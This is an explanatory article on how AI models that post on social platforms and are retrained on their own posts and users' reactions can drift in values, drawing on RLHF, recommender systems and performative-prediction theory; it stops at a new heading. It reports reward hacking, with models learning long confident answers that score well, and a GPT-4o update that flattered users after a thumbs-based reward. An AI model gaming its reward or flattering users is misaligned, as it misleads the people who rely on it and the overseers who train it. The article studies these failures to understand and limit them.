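# AI models whose training data, feedback and outputs share one platform

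## How a model, its readers and its training data form a loop

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some companies give these models social media accounts that post and receive replies from users, such as Grok on X and Microsoft's Tay on Twitter in 2016. If the platform's owner also trains the model, it can train the next version partly on the previous version's posts and people's reactions to them. This creates a closed loop, in which a model's outputs help produce the data that later shapes the same model. The question is whether such a loop can change a model's values, how it would do so, and what stops it.

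### How developers train a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, until it predicts that text well. Most of the text comes from the web, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that it includes social media. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model from Meta that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar.

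Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers. Next they ask people to compare answers, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts human approval as a single number. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Another language model can replace the human judges.

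The reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident answers because these scored well, even though they were no more helpful. Getting a high reward in ways the designers did not want is called reward hacking. To limit it, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the new model's answers become less like those of the model they started from. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point within one round of training. If the next round starts from the new model, the penalty compares answers with that model's instead of the original's.

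A trained model can also look things up without changing its weights. It issues a search query, and software adds the results to the context, the text the model reads before answering. Search results fill the context quickly, so somebody has to decide which ones to keep or shorten. On a platform, that choice determines which posts the model sees.

### What a recommender system does

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user of a platform sees. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the central step is to estimate how likely the user is to engage with each available post, then sort the posts by that estimate. Engagement means recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The estimates draw on billions of data points from the past activity of the user and similar users, according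 to a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center.

Platforms measure engagement differently. Facebook takes a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube predicts how long a person will watch. The choice of measure affects what people make. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by clicks, and misleading or sexualized preview images became ubiquitous.

Platforms rank by engagement because it keeps users. Cunningham (2023) reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more, and stay longer, than people with chronological ones. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute ties this to revenue, since platforms sell users' attention to advertisers. Engagement is not a measure of approval, however, because it includes angry replies and likes from people who found a post funny but thought it wrong.

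### One post, followed round the loop

In an invented example, a platform runs a model that answers whenever someone mentions its account. A user asks whether her city should close its main street to cars. The model's answer is mostly sensible, but it includes a line mocking people who drive to the gym. The recommender system predicts that the answer will get many replies and therefore ranks it high in thousands of feeds. People like it, and some copy the gym line into their own posts. Some drivers reply furiously, which pushes the thread further up.

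The next day someone in another town asks about a bus lane. The model searches the platform, finds the thread with its own answer in it, and writes something in the same tone. In this part of the loop, the context channel, the model reads platform posts, including its own, while composing an answer. This works within seconds and doesn't change the model's weights. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes the same mechanism within a single long conversation, where the model's earlier outputs remain in the context and become premises for its later ones. The effect lasts as long as the model can find the text, so the jeering should stop if the owner deletes the thread or switches off the search.

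Over the following weeks the owner's engineers collect the likes and replies and turn them into a score, which becomes a training reward. This is the reaction channel, which can also draw on ratings or continued use. Jeering answers have scored well, so training makes them more common, possibly on subjects unrelated to traffic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar reward in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT was a chat product with no public feed, but the step from click to reward is the same.

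A round of this kind can take days to weeks, because post-training can take much less computation than pretraining. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Owners may release the results less often than they could. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

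Some months later, the owner assembles the text for the next base model and includes the thread. This is the text channel, in which platform posts become training text for the next version. To keep the model from learning from itself, an engineer could remove everything its account had posted. The copies of the gym line would survive this filter because people wrote them. The model influenced these copies, but they look like fresh data, meaning data it has neither produced nor influenced.

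The channels also affect one another. An answer that takes its tone from a retrieved thread can receive likes, which then count toward the reward. By the time the new base model arrives, the platform may hold months of posts from a model that the reaction channel has already altered.

### What counts as value drift

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "values" to mean the positions that underlie a model's answers to questions that call for judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, took five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer's stance was supportive, opposed or neutral. They averaged these probabilities over each topic to get the model's value on it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses a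 broader notion, disposition, which covers stable tendencies to act, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down.

Value drift, in the sense that matters for a closed loop, covers both. It is a lasting change over successive versions, unintended by the developer, in what a model favours, endorses or is willing to do. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a shift between a simulated character's first two conversations and its whole conversation history, and reports low rates. That finding concerns steadiness in conversation, and a model that keeps a character perfectly steady could still have different leanings after retraining.

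Loss of quality is easy to confuse with value drift because the same process can cause both. When developers repeatedly train a model on its own output, rare facts and styles can drop out and small mistakes can grow, which is called model collapse. Lambert judges that developers can largely avoid this by mixing in human data and filtering well. But a model's values can change without making it less capable. Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The probability that it took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, moved 0.15 towards support instead. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall in their experiments.

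They say the neutrality likely came from GPT-3.5, which tended to answer that way. If so, one model's manner passed to another through saved text, which is a single round of the text channel. But that round was fine-tuning on chat logs, and platform posts within a huge pretraining set may have a weaker effect.

AI systems can also change their users. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants and found that interacting with a biased AI system strengthened people's own biases more than interacting with other people did. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, found sudden and lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new GPT versions came out, although variety rose in some cases. Both studies measured changes in people, which in a closed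 loop become value drift only if they return to the model through training.

The owner can also change a model deliberately. When the GPT-4o update turned out to flatter users, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. Anyone comparing answers from week to week would have seen the model's manner change twice, though the loop caused neither change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider changing how it delivers the same model and replacing the model while keeping its name. Outsiders can miss both events, and without the owner's records they can mistake either for drift.

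Intention makes drift awkward to define. A change in behaviour counts as drift if the developer did not intend it, even if the developer deliberately made the training change that caused it. If an owner wants a ruder model and trains one, that is an edit. OpenAI's case was drift because it added the thumbs signal on purpose but did not want the flattery. Kaplan notes the same pattern in other training experiments, where harmful change came as a side effect.

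### Why a shared platform differs from the open web

Usually, the training text comes from many websites and the ratings come from people hired to give them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test and gave them written instructions, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The contractors had not written the web pages the model learned from, and they had no stake in a thread about a bus lane. If the model learned to jeer from those pages, the contractors could give its jeering responses lower ratings.

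On a shared platform, the same population supplies the training data, the feedback and the search results. The users who wrote the gym jokes also press the like button, and the model finds their threads when it searches. Suppose three signals guide a model, each with an error of variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of the three then has an error of variance s²(1 + 2ρ)/3. With independent errors, that is a third of s². With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.87 of s², so adding the second and third signals reduces the variance by only 13%. Developers don't literally average these signals, but correlated errors also limit the benefit of combining them in other ways. A larger crowd doesn't help much either, because millions of raters reduce random error far more than 40 contractors can, but don't reduce a bias they all share.

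Qiu and colleagues identify a further problem they call double-counting. A model picks up an opinion from its users and repeats it. The users mistake the model for an independent source and grow more confident in the opinion, and the developers then treat that confidence as new information about what people think. On a shared platform, the same opinion can return to the model through rewards, training text and search results.

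The feed adds another distortion because it chooses who sees each post. It tends to show a post to people likely to engage with it, so the likes come from a selected group. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the theory of learning when deploying a model changes its future data, points out that recommendations can also be self-fulfilling. If the system expects a visitor to like a video, it displays the video prominently, which brings it more clicks.

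The channels also share an owner. If a company gives replies too much weight in its ranking formula, angry threads rise in the feed. The model may then find those threads more easily, and they attract more of the reactions used to reward it and make up more of the next version's training text. No single company controls all of these channels on the open web. An owner who noticed the mistake could also correct it in every channel at once.

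The contrast is one of degree, since hired annotators also share biases and the open web now contains plenty of text from language models. Lambert lists a preference for long answers and for flattery among the annotators' biases. Sharing users and an owner could make errors on a platform correlate strongly enough to matter, but finding out whether they do on a real platform requires measurement.

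### Which evidence bears on which channel

No published study appears to have followed all three channels through many rounds, so the evidence comes from separate kinds of research. The theory of repeated retraining covers the reaction and text channels in the abstract. Simulations of recommender systems and field experiments on social media feeds cover the steps between a post and the data it generates, where ranking changes what people see, like and write. Experiments that train or steer models by audience reactions bear mainly on the reaction channel, as do company reports on retraining from live users. Experiments that retrain models on platform text bear on the text channel. The context channel is easiest to see in the record of Grok and Tay, but its effects there are mixed with those of the owners' own edits. Measurements across model versions can detect a change in values from any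 channel, but cannot by themselves identify which one caused it. Tests of ways to break the loop concern all three channels.

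## Theory of repeated retraining

Economists debated loops of this kind long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast published with enough authority changes what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the first formal reply to the 1950s, when Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, a graph of outcome against forecast must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal, at least once.

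Performative prediction takes the same problem into machine learning. For a closed loop, it asks whether repeated retraining comes to rest, and where.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They describe a model by its parameters, θ. A distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that appear once the owner deploys that model. These data can include what people post and how they react. A loss function scores the model's error on each example. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), the data that result from its own deployment.

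The owner normally doesn't know the distribution map and sees only the data that the current model has produced. The obvious course is to train the model that does best on those data, deploy it, collect new data and start again. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has induced would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data it would induce. The paper uses the example of a biased coin to show that these two properties differ.

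The coin has a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the loss is the squared error. The coin actually lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. On a platform, X could be 1 for jokes and −1 for sober posts, and heads could mean that a user likes the post. Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. Without the predictions' influence, users like 60% of the jokes and 40% of the sober posts. When the model predicts more likes for jokes, the feed shows them more prominently and they get more likes.

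Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and approaches μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.143. The stable model at that value predicts that users will like 64.3% of the jokes, and they do. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. It predicts 75%, but users like only 67.5%. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230 for the stable model, because it moves the share of liked jokes further from 50%, which makes users' responses easier to predict. Retraining the optimal model would lower θ from 0.25 to 0.175, and further retraining would bring it towards 0.143.

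### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least average distance probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the parameters change. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

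The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining produces from them.

1. G(φ) minimizes the average loss on D(φ), so the slope of that loss at G(φ) is zero.
2. D(θ) and D(φ) differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. The slope at the same point, measured on D(θ) instead, is therefore at most βε times that distance.
3. Strong convexity makes the slope at least γ times the distance to the minimum, and the minimum on D(θ) is G(θ).
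4. Together these put G(θ) and G(φ) at most εβ/γ times as far apart as θ and φ were.

If that factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two possible models closer together. Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged.

At or beyond the limit, retraining can fail in several ways. Suppose the loss is the squared error, for which the limit γ/β is 1, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, the model settles at 2. With ε = 1, it rises by 1 every round and no stable model exists. With a larger ε, it diverges unless it starts at the one value that retraining leaves unchanged. Retrained models can also alternate forever between 1 and 0, as they do if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A platform could produce such a jump in outcomes if a post either makes a trending list or doesn't.

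The limit describes the worst case, so a loop that exceeds it may still converge. In a simulation with data on 18,357 loan applicants, Perdomo and colleagues tried retraining with one small gradient descent step at a time. This method converged when sensitivity was low, even though none of their settings met the condition of the corresponding theorem.

A more serious difficulty is that the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring strong convexity only in the predictions, a condition that common losses meet. In exchange, it needs a stricter assumption about people's reactions. The assumption is that deploying a model can make existing kinds of example more or less common, within bounds, but cannot introduce new kinds. This fits poorly with a platform where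 a new joke from a model can spread to all the users. The paper's experiments also used a network with one small hidden layer to predict loan defaults, which is much simpler than a language model.

Another way past the limit is to use a random mixture of models instead of a single one. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, no single model is stable, and in other cases a stable model exists but no efficient method of finding it is known. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a random mixture of past models can be stable however people respond, provided the owner trains with a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all the data gathered so far has this property for strongly convex losses. In the alternating example, this method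 approaches the optimal prediction of one half, while retraining on only the latest data keeps alternating.

Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. This condition concerns accuracy, so a stable mixture could still contain both a blunt version and a flattering one, and users would get whichever was running.

### Learning and steering

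A model can lower its performative risk in two ways. Suppose φ is the current model and θ is a candidate to replace it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways by adding and subtracting the loss of θ on today's data, D(φ). The performative risk of θ is then that loss plus the change in loss when deploying θ turns D(φ) into D(θ). They use "learning" for reducing the loss on today's data and "steering" for moving the data to where the loss is smaller.

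The coin example illustrates steering. Suppose the stable model, 0.143, is in use and 0.25 is the candidate to replace it. On today's data the candidate's loss is 0.241, which is worse than the stable model's 0.230. But deploying the candidate pushes users further towards jokes, which lowers its loss by 0.016, to below the stable model's. An owner who chooses the model with the lowest performative risk would therefore choose the one that describes current users less well and changes them more.

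Ordinary retraining does not reward a model for how it would later change people, because it compares all candidates on the same existing data. The models still change people, but only as a side effect. An A/B test can reward such changes. The owner gives two versions to two groups of users, waits, and keeps the version with the better numbers, which include the effects of any change that version caused in its users. A reward based on continued use can do the same if the developers measure it after users have had time to change. Simulations of recommender systems test whether training produces models that get better results by changing users.

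When a model has little influence on its data, steering that data can reduce its loss only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the greatest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Even so, a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because retraining such a model on the data it brings about leaves it unchanged.

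### When the model's influence is strong

The assumption that a model only weakly influences its future training data is doubtful on a platform where a model writes many of the posts and a recommender system spreads them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) drops this assumption and supposes instead that part of the training target, the stable signal, does not depend on the deployed model. In Hardt's example, the time visitors spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction.

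Let S be the stable signal for some item and f_t the current model's prediction. Suppose the average outcome is aS + bf_t, where b is the feedback strength. The owner trains the next model to minimize the squared error plus a penalty, k times the square of the prediction, which discourages large values. Apart from noise that no prediction can remove, training has to find the number v that minimizes

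(v − aS − bf_t)² + kv²

The slope of this expression is zero when (1 + k)v = aS + bf_t, so the next model is

f_{t+1} = (aS + bf_t)/(1 + k)

Setting f_{t+1} equal to f_t gives the resting point, aS/(1 + k − b). Subtracting the resting point from both sides shows that each round multiplies the difference between f_t and the resting point by b/(1 + k).

Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so that nine tenths of the outcome comes from the model's own prediction. Without a penalty, each round multiplies the error by 0.9, and the prediction settles at S. This happens despite the signal's small weight because the signal pushes in the same direction every round, while the model's contribution only repeats the previous prediction. The error takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial size. At the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, 22 rounds would take more than four years.

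With b = 1.2 and no penalty, the error grows by a fifth each round and is ten times as large after 13 rounds. A penalty of k = 0.5 reduces the growth factor to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, so retraining converges again. A large enough penalty makes retraining converge for any feedback strength. The same equations hold for clicks if the log-odds of a click, rather than its probability, are a weighted sum of signal and prediction.

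Convergence is not clearly good when the concern is value drift. Suppose f measures how strongly a model favours a jeering style. The resting point depends on S, a, b and k, but not on f_0, the value for the model that the developers started with. By the time retraining has converged, the drift is complete and the tone they originally chose no longer has any effect.

With a = 0.1 and no penalty, the resting point is 0.2S when b = 0.5, S when b = 0.9, and 2S when b = 0.95. A mild preference among users can therefore become a strong lean in the model. Hardt also lets the feedback strength vary by item. If users care equally about two topics but posts on one spread more readily, the model ends up with a stronger lean on that topic.

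Hardt's penalty pulls predictions towards zero. The usual post-training penalty pulls a language model towards a reference model instead, and the choice of reference makes a large difference. The same algebra, with (v − reference)² in place of v², gives these results for a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and k = 0.5:

| The penalty pulls towards | Each round multiplies the error by | Resting point |
|---|---|---|
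| Zero | 0.60 | 0.17S |
| The original model, f_0 | 0.60 | 0.17S + 0.83f_0 |
| The previous round's model | 0.93 | S |

A penalty tied to the original model permanently preserves five sixths of that model's lean. A penalty tied to the previous round's model only slows the drift, which ends in the same place as it would with no penalty. With b = 1.2, this second penalty would not prevent runaway growth, because the factor would still be 1.13. The calculation reduces a language model to a single number, but it is a reason to ask any developer who retrains in a loop which model the penalty is tied to.

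Another of Hardt's remedies is normalization, which rescales the set of predictions to a fixed size after every round. If the stable signal's weight a and the feedback b are both positive, the predictions converge to the direction of the signal, except when they start in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the two by at most b/(a + b), which is 0.92 for a = 0.1 and b = 1.2. The direction gives the relative scores of the items, which is all a recommender system needs if it only has to sort posts. Normalization does not recover the signal's size, so an owner could not learn from it whether users like jokes slightly more or much more than sober posts.

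The theory also makes it possible to measure feedback strength before the loop settles. Successive changes in the model shrink or grow by the same factor, b/(1 + k), so three consecutive versions are enough to estimate it. If a measured lean rises by 0.10 in one round and by 0.08 in the next, the factor is 0.8 and a further rise of 0.32 is still to come. The estimate is valid only if the signal and the feedback strength stay constant over those rounds. If users' tastes shift at the same time, the estimate mixes the effect of that shift with the effect of feedback.

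### Language models trained on mixed text

Hardt applies the same idea to the text channel. With unlimited data and perfect training, a language model would exactly reproduce the word probabilities in its training text. Let P* be the distribution of fresh text and P_t that of the current model's output. If the model produces a share λ of the new training text, then

P_{t+1} = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t

and the difference from P* shrinks by a factor of λ each round. With 90% synthetic text it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth, and with 50% it takes four. The fresh share can even decline over time, as long as the shares still add up to infinity.

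If all the text is synthetic, λ is 1 and retraining leaves the model unchanged. This result assumes unlimited data. The experiments on model collapse, which seem to contradict it, train on finite samples.

The error falls more and more slowly if the owner keeps all the old data and adds to it, as developers often do. Suppose a tenth of each addition is fresh. After t rounds the pool is roughly t times as large as one addition, so the newest fresh text makes up only about 0.1/t of it. Each round shrinks the error by about that fraction, so over many rounds the error falls as t to the power −0.1. Going from round 10 to round 10,000 would only halve it. The exponent is minus the fresh share of each addition, so if half of each addition were fresh, the error would fall as one over the square root of t.

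Hardt treats P* as high-quality text, which makes slow convergence a disadvantage. On a platform, slow convergence could be an advantage if the original pool is carefully chosen and the fresh text consists of users' posts, because the "error" is then whatever the model still retains from the original pool. Suppose that pool is as large as one round's additions. After ten rounds of accumulation, 81% of the original difference remains, compared with 35% if the owner trains each version only on the latest mixture. Keeping old data therefore slows drift towards the platform, but it also slows recovery if the original pool was the problem.

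### What the stable signal may contain

Hardt proves that repeated retraining converges to a signal S, provided only that S does not depend on the model. He concludes that if a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, repeated optimization will eventually settle on quality. The proofs support a weaker claim, because S could also be a steady taste for flattery. If users respond equally to accuracy and to flattery, then S is half flattery, and retraining will converge to it as reliably as it would to accuracy. The flattering GPT-4o update gives some reason to expect this.

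The platform's rules can also become part of the training signal. A ranking formula that gives heavy weight to replies favors provocative answers, whichever version of the language model is running. Retraining would teach the model this bias along with people's real preferences. To separate the two, the owner would need a measure of quality collected outside the feed.

The signal may also change over time. Hardt shows that the starting model still loses its influence in this case if the feedback is weak enough in every round, but the model may never settle at a fixed point. If users' tastes follow a cycle, the model eventually follows a cycle too. Two versions from different points in the cycle would differ in values, even though the loop was behaving as the theory predicts.

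Fresh text causes a different problem, because people copy what they read. Suppose an owner believes that 30% of the training text is fresh because people wrote it, but a third of that text repeats the model's output. Only 20% is then fresh, so each round multiplies the error by 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the error takes 11 rounds instead of seven to fall below a tenth of its original size. Copying on this scale slows convergence but doesn't change the end point. The damage is greater if people adopt the model's views as their own, because that changes the signal.

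A less obvious assumption is that every kind of example keeps appearing in the data. Hardt allows deployment to make some kinds much rarer, provided that none disappear. Prediction systems can often meet this condition, because a video with a low predicted score still exists and a few people watch it. A language model trained on users' reactions may fail to meet it, because if an early reward model scores plain answers too low, the language model may stop writing them, and users then cannot show that they like them. The mistaken score can persist even though users' preferences have not changed.

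### Users who remember

The distribution map assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, whatever came before. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces it with a transition map, in which the next data depend on both the new model and the previous data. Its convergence theorem requires the sensitivity to be below 1/(1 + β/γ), which is stricter than the limit of γ/β for the distribution map.

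In an example with squared error, retraining converges if ε is below 1 when users have no memory, but ε must be below one half when they do. With memory, each new outcome is 1, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the model's prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so that outcome counts twice, and each change between successive models is 2ε times the one before. If ε is 0.6, each change is 0.6 times the one before without memory and 1.2 times with it, so the changes shrink in the first case and grow in the second.

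Memory does not always destabilize retraining, though. Brown and colleagues also consider a population in which some groups respond to the current model and others to versions from several rounds ago. Retraining still converges under the original limit, but more slowly. The limit is lower in the squared-error example because past outcomes add a second influence to the model's own, whereas here people only react late.

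A simulation of the second case used three groups of loan applicants. At the two lower sensitivities, accuracy reached a high level long before the models stopped changing. A developer who watched only accuracy could therefore conclude that a loop had settled while the model was still changing.

Memory can also remove the stable signal. In an invented example, each new model's lean towards flattery is 90% the old model's lean and 10% its users' taste for flattery. If the users' taste never changed, the model would converge to it. But if users also move 5% of the way towards the model each round, the gap shrinks by 15% a round and the two converge to one third of the model's starting lean plus two thirds of the users' starting taste. If the model started at 0.6 and the users at 0, both would end up at 0.2. The model's starting point then has a permanent effect, which retraining cannot remove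 because the people who supply the data have changed. This is a simple version of the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues looked for.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats planning ahead for users who remember earlier models as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning. The state is the current distribution of data, the action is the choice of model to deploy, and each action changes the state that the next one faces. An owner who minimizes long-term loss therefore chooses models partly for how they will change users. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model by its loss once users have fully adapted to it. Their bound on the distance between this model and a stable one is 1/(1 − ε) times the bound without memory, or twice as large when ε = 0.5, which leaves the owner more room to steer users.

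None of these papers measures sensitivity on a real platform. Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to determine how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional statements that retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly to the model or to its own past.

### Several models at once

Large platforms carry the output of more than one model. Users paste in answers from other companies' chatbots, and those companies may train on text from the platform. Suppose two models each learn from outcomes equal to aS, plus b times their own prediction, plus c times the other's. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.4, either model would settle alone. Together, the distance of their average prediction from its resting point is multiplied by 1.1 each round, while the difference between their predictions is multiplied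 by 0.3. The predictions therefore quickly become alike, but their average keeps moving away from the resting point. Hardt's general theorem covers such cases, because it allows one prediction to influence another. Convergence then depends on the strongest combined feedback, here b + c, so an owner who measured only b would wrongly conclude that the loop was safe.

Farina and Perdomo extend their mixture result to this setting, again without assuming a limit on how strongly people respond. If every owner uses a no-regret algorithm, the history of all the deployed models forms a joint mixture in which no owner could have done better by switching to another fixed model. The mixture consists of combinations of versions that ran together, so one owner cannot reproduce it by drawing at random from its own old versions.

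Having several models also makes fresh data harder to identify. A filter that removes posts written by the owner's model would miss posts written by another company's model that had trained on them. In the two-model example, the filter might reduce b but would not change c.

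## Simulations of recommender systems

Recommender systems were retraining on behaviour they had helped to cause long before language models had social media accounts. To simulate this loop, researchers have to specify how people respond to what they see, which the theory of repeated retraining leaves open. But they know every simulated user's true preferences, which no platform can observe, and they can rerun the loop with the same users and a different recommender.

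### Similar behaviour from unchanged tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Each item has a utility for each user, which is how much she benefits from consuming it, and she knows about 98% of that utility in advance. At every step, each user consumes one item she has not had before, choosing the one with the highest known utility after multiplying by n^−0.8, where n is the item's place in the recommended list. She therefore chooses the item in tenth place over the one in first place only if its known utility is more than 6.3 times as high. Ten new items arrive at every step. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but the schedules it describes add up to 100.

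The simulations compared four common recommendation methods with a random recommender and an ideal one given every item's true utility to each user. One method ranks items by popularity, another by how well their attributes match the user, and a third by what the user's friends consumed. The fourth, matrix factorization, infers users' tastes from the pattern of past choices. In some runs, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps. In others, it retrained at each of the last 90 steps on all the behaviour so far.

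They measured how alike two users were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had. They paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar, then subtracted the pair's index under ideal recommendations from its index under the recommender. When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every method except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and this difference kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users with lower utility generally behaved more like their nearest neighbour.

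The cause is that when a user picks an item because it is at the top of the list, the log records the choice as evidence of her taste, and the next recommender puts similar items at the top. An owner reading the log would conclude that users' tastes had become more alike, though they had not changed. Retraining did not recover these stable tastes in 90 rounds, although Hardt's theory might lead one to expect that it would. Some of the methods could not have recovered them in any number of rounds, since ranking by popularity gives everyone the same list. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the logged choices raised utility and made users' choices less alike.

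### When interests run to extremes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interests change as she uses the system. Her interest μ in each of 100 items starts between −1 and 1. At each of 5,000 steps the system shows her five items, and she clicks on each with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−μ). Clicking on an item changes her interest in it by δ and not clicking changes it by −δ, where δ is fixed for each item at a value between −0.01 and 0.01. The expected change is δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1). If δ is positive, an interest above zero therefore tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely, and an interest below zero tends to fall.

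Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove two theorems about an item that the system never stops showing. The first assumes that the user's interest in the item always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. The interest will then eventually pass any bound, although it may come back. The second also assumes that each change in interest has a maximum size and that, once the interest is extreme, the average change moves it further out by at least a fixed amount. The interest then goes to plus or minus infinity, so it eventually stops coming back.

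The first condition is very easy to meet. Even a user with a negative δ, who tires of whatever she clicks on, meets it eventually, because a long enough run of chance steps will pass any bound. With steps of 0.01, this would take an extremely long time. The second theorem matters more in practice. Jiang and colleagues apply it to every item in their simulation, but it holds only for those with a positive δ, about half of them.

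The simulations compared five recommenders by how far the whole set of interests had moved per step, averaged over 30 runs. Drift was fastest under the two recommenders that had accurate information about the user. The fastest was given each δ and always showed the items with the largest δ, and the second fastest was given the user's exact current interests and showed the top five. Drift was slower under Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), two standard algorithms that learn from clicks while sometimes trying uncertain items. It was slowest under random recommendations, though interests still kept drifting away from where they started. Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five.

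Exploration, meaning showing items other than the current favourites, had a mixed effect. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the scores of the recommender that knew the user's interests, drift sped up, because the noise uncovered items with a larger δ. More noise slowed it down. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) tests a more directed form of exploration, in which the recommender occasionally shows people content that differs from their current opinion. In a simulation of 100 people over 30 steps, this limited the drift to extremes but reduced engagement somewhat.

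A growing pool of items worked better, since a user's interest in an item cannot drift without limit if the system shows that item only a limited number of times. Jiang and colleagues set the pool size at step t to 100 + 5t^η and ran the simulation for 10,000 steps. With η = 0.5, drift stopped under random recommendations and nearly stopped under UCB, which has to show every new item once before repeating an old one. Thompson sampling needed η = 1, which adds five items per step. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge drifted at every growth rate because they did not have to show the new items.

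An item in this model can be a category as well as a single post, so a social platform that gets new posts every second doesn't necessarily have a fast-growing pool of items. If people's interest attaches to a jeering style, for example, a thousand new jeering posts add nothing to the pool.

### How the assumed user decides the result

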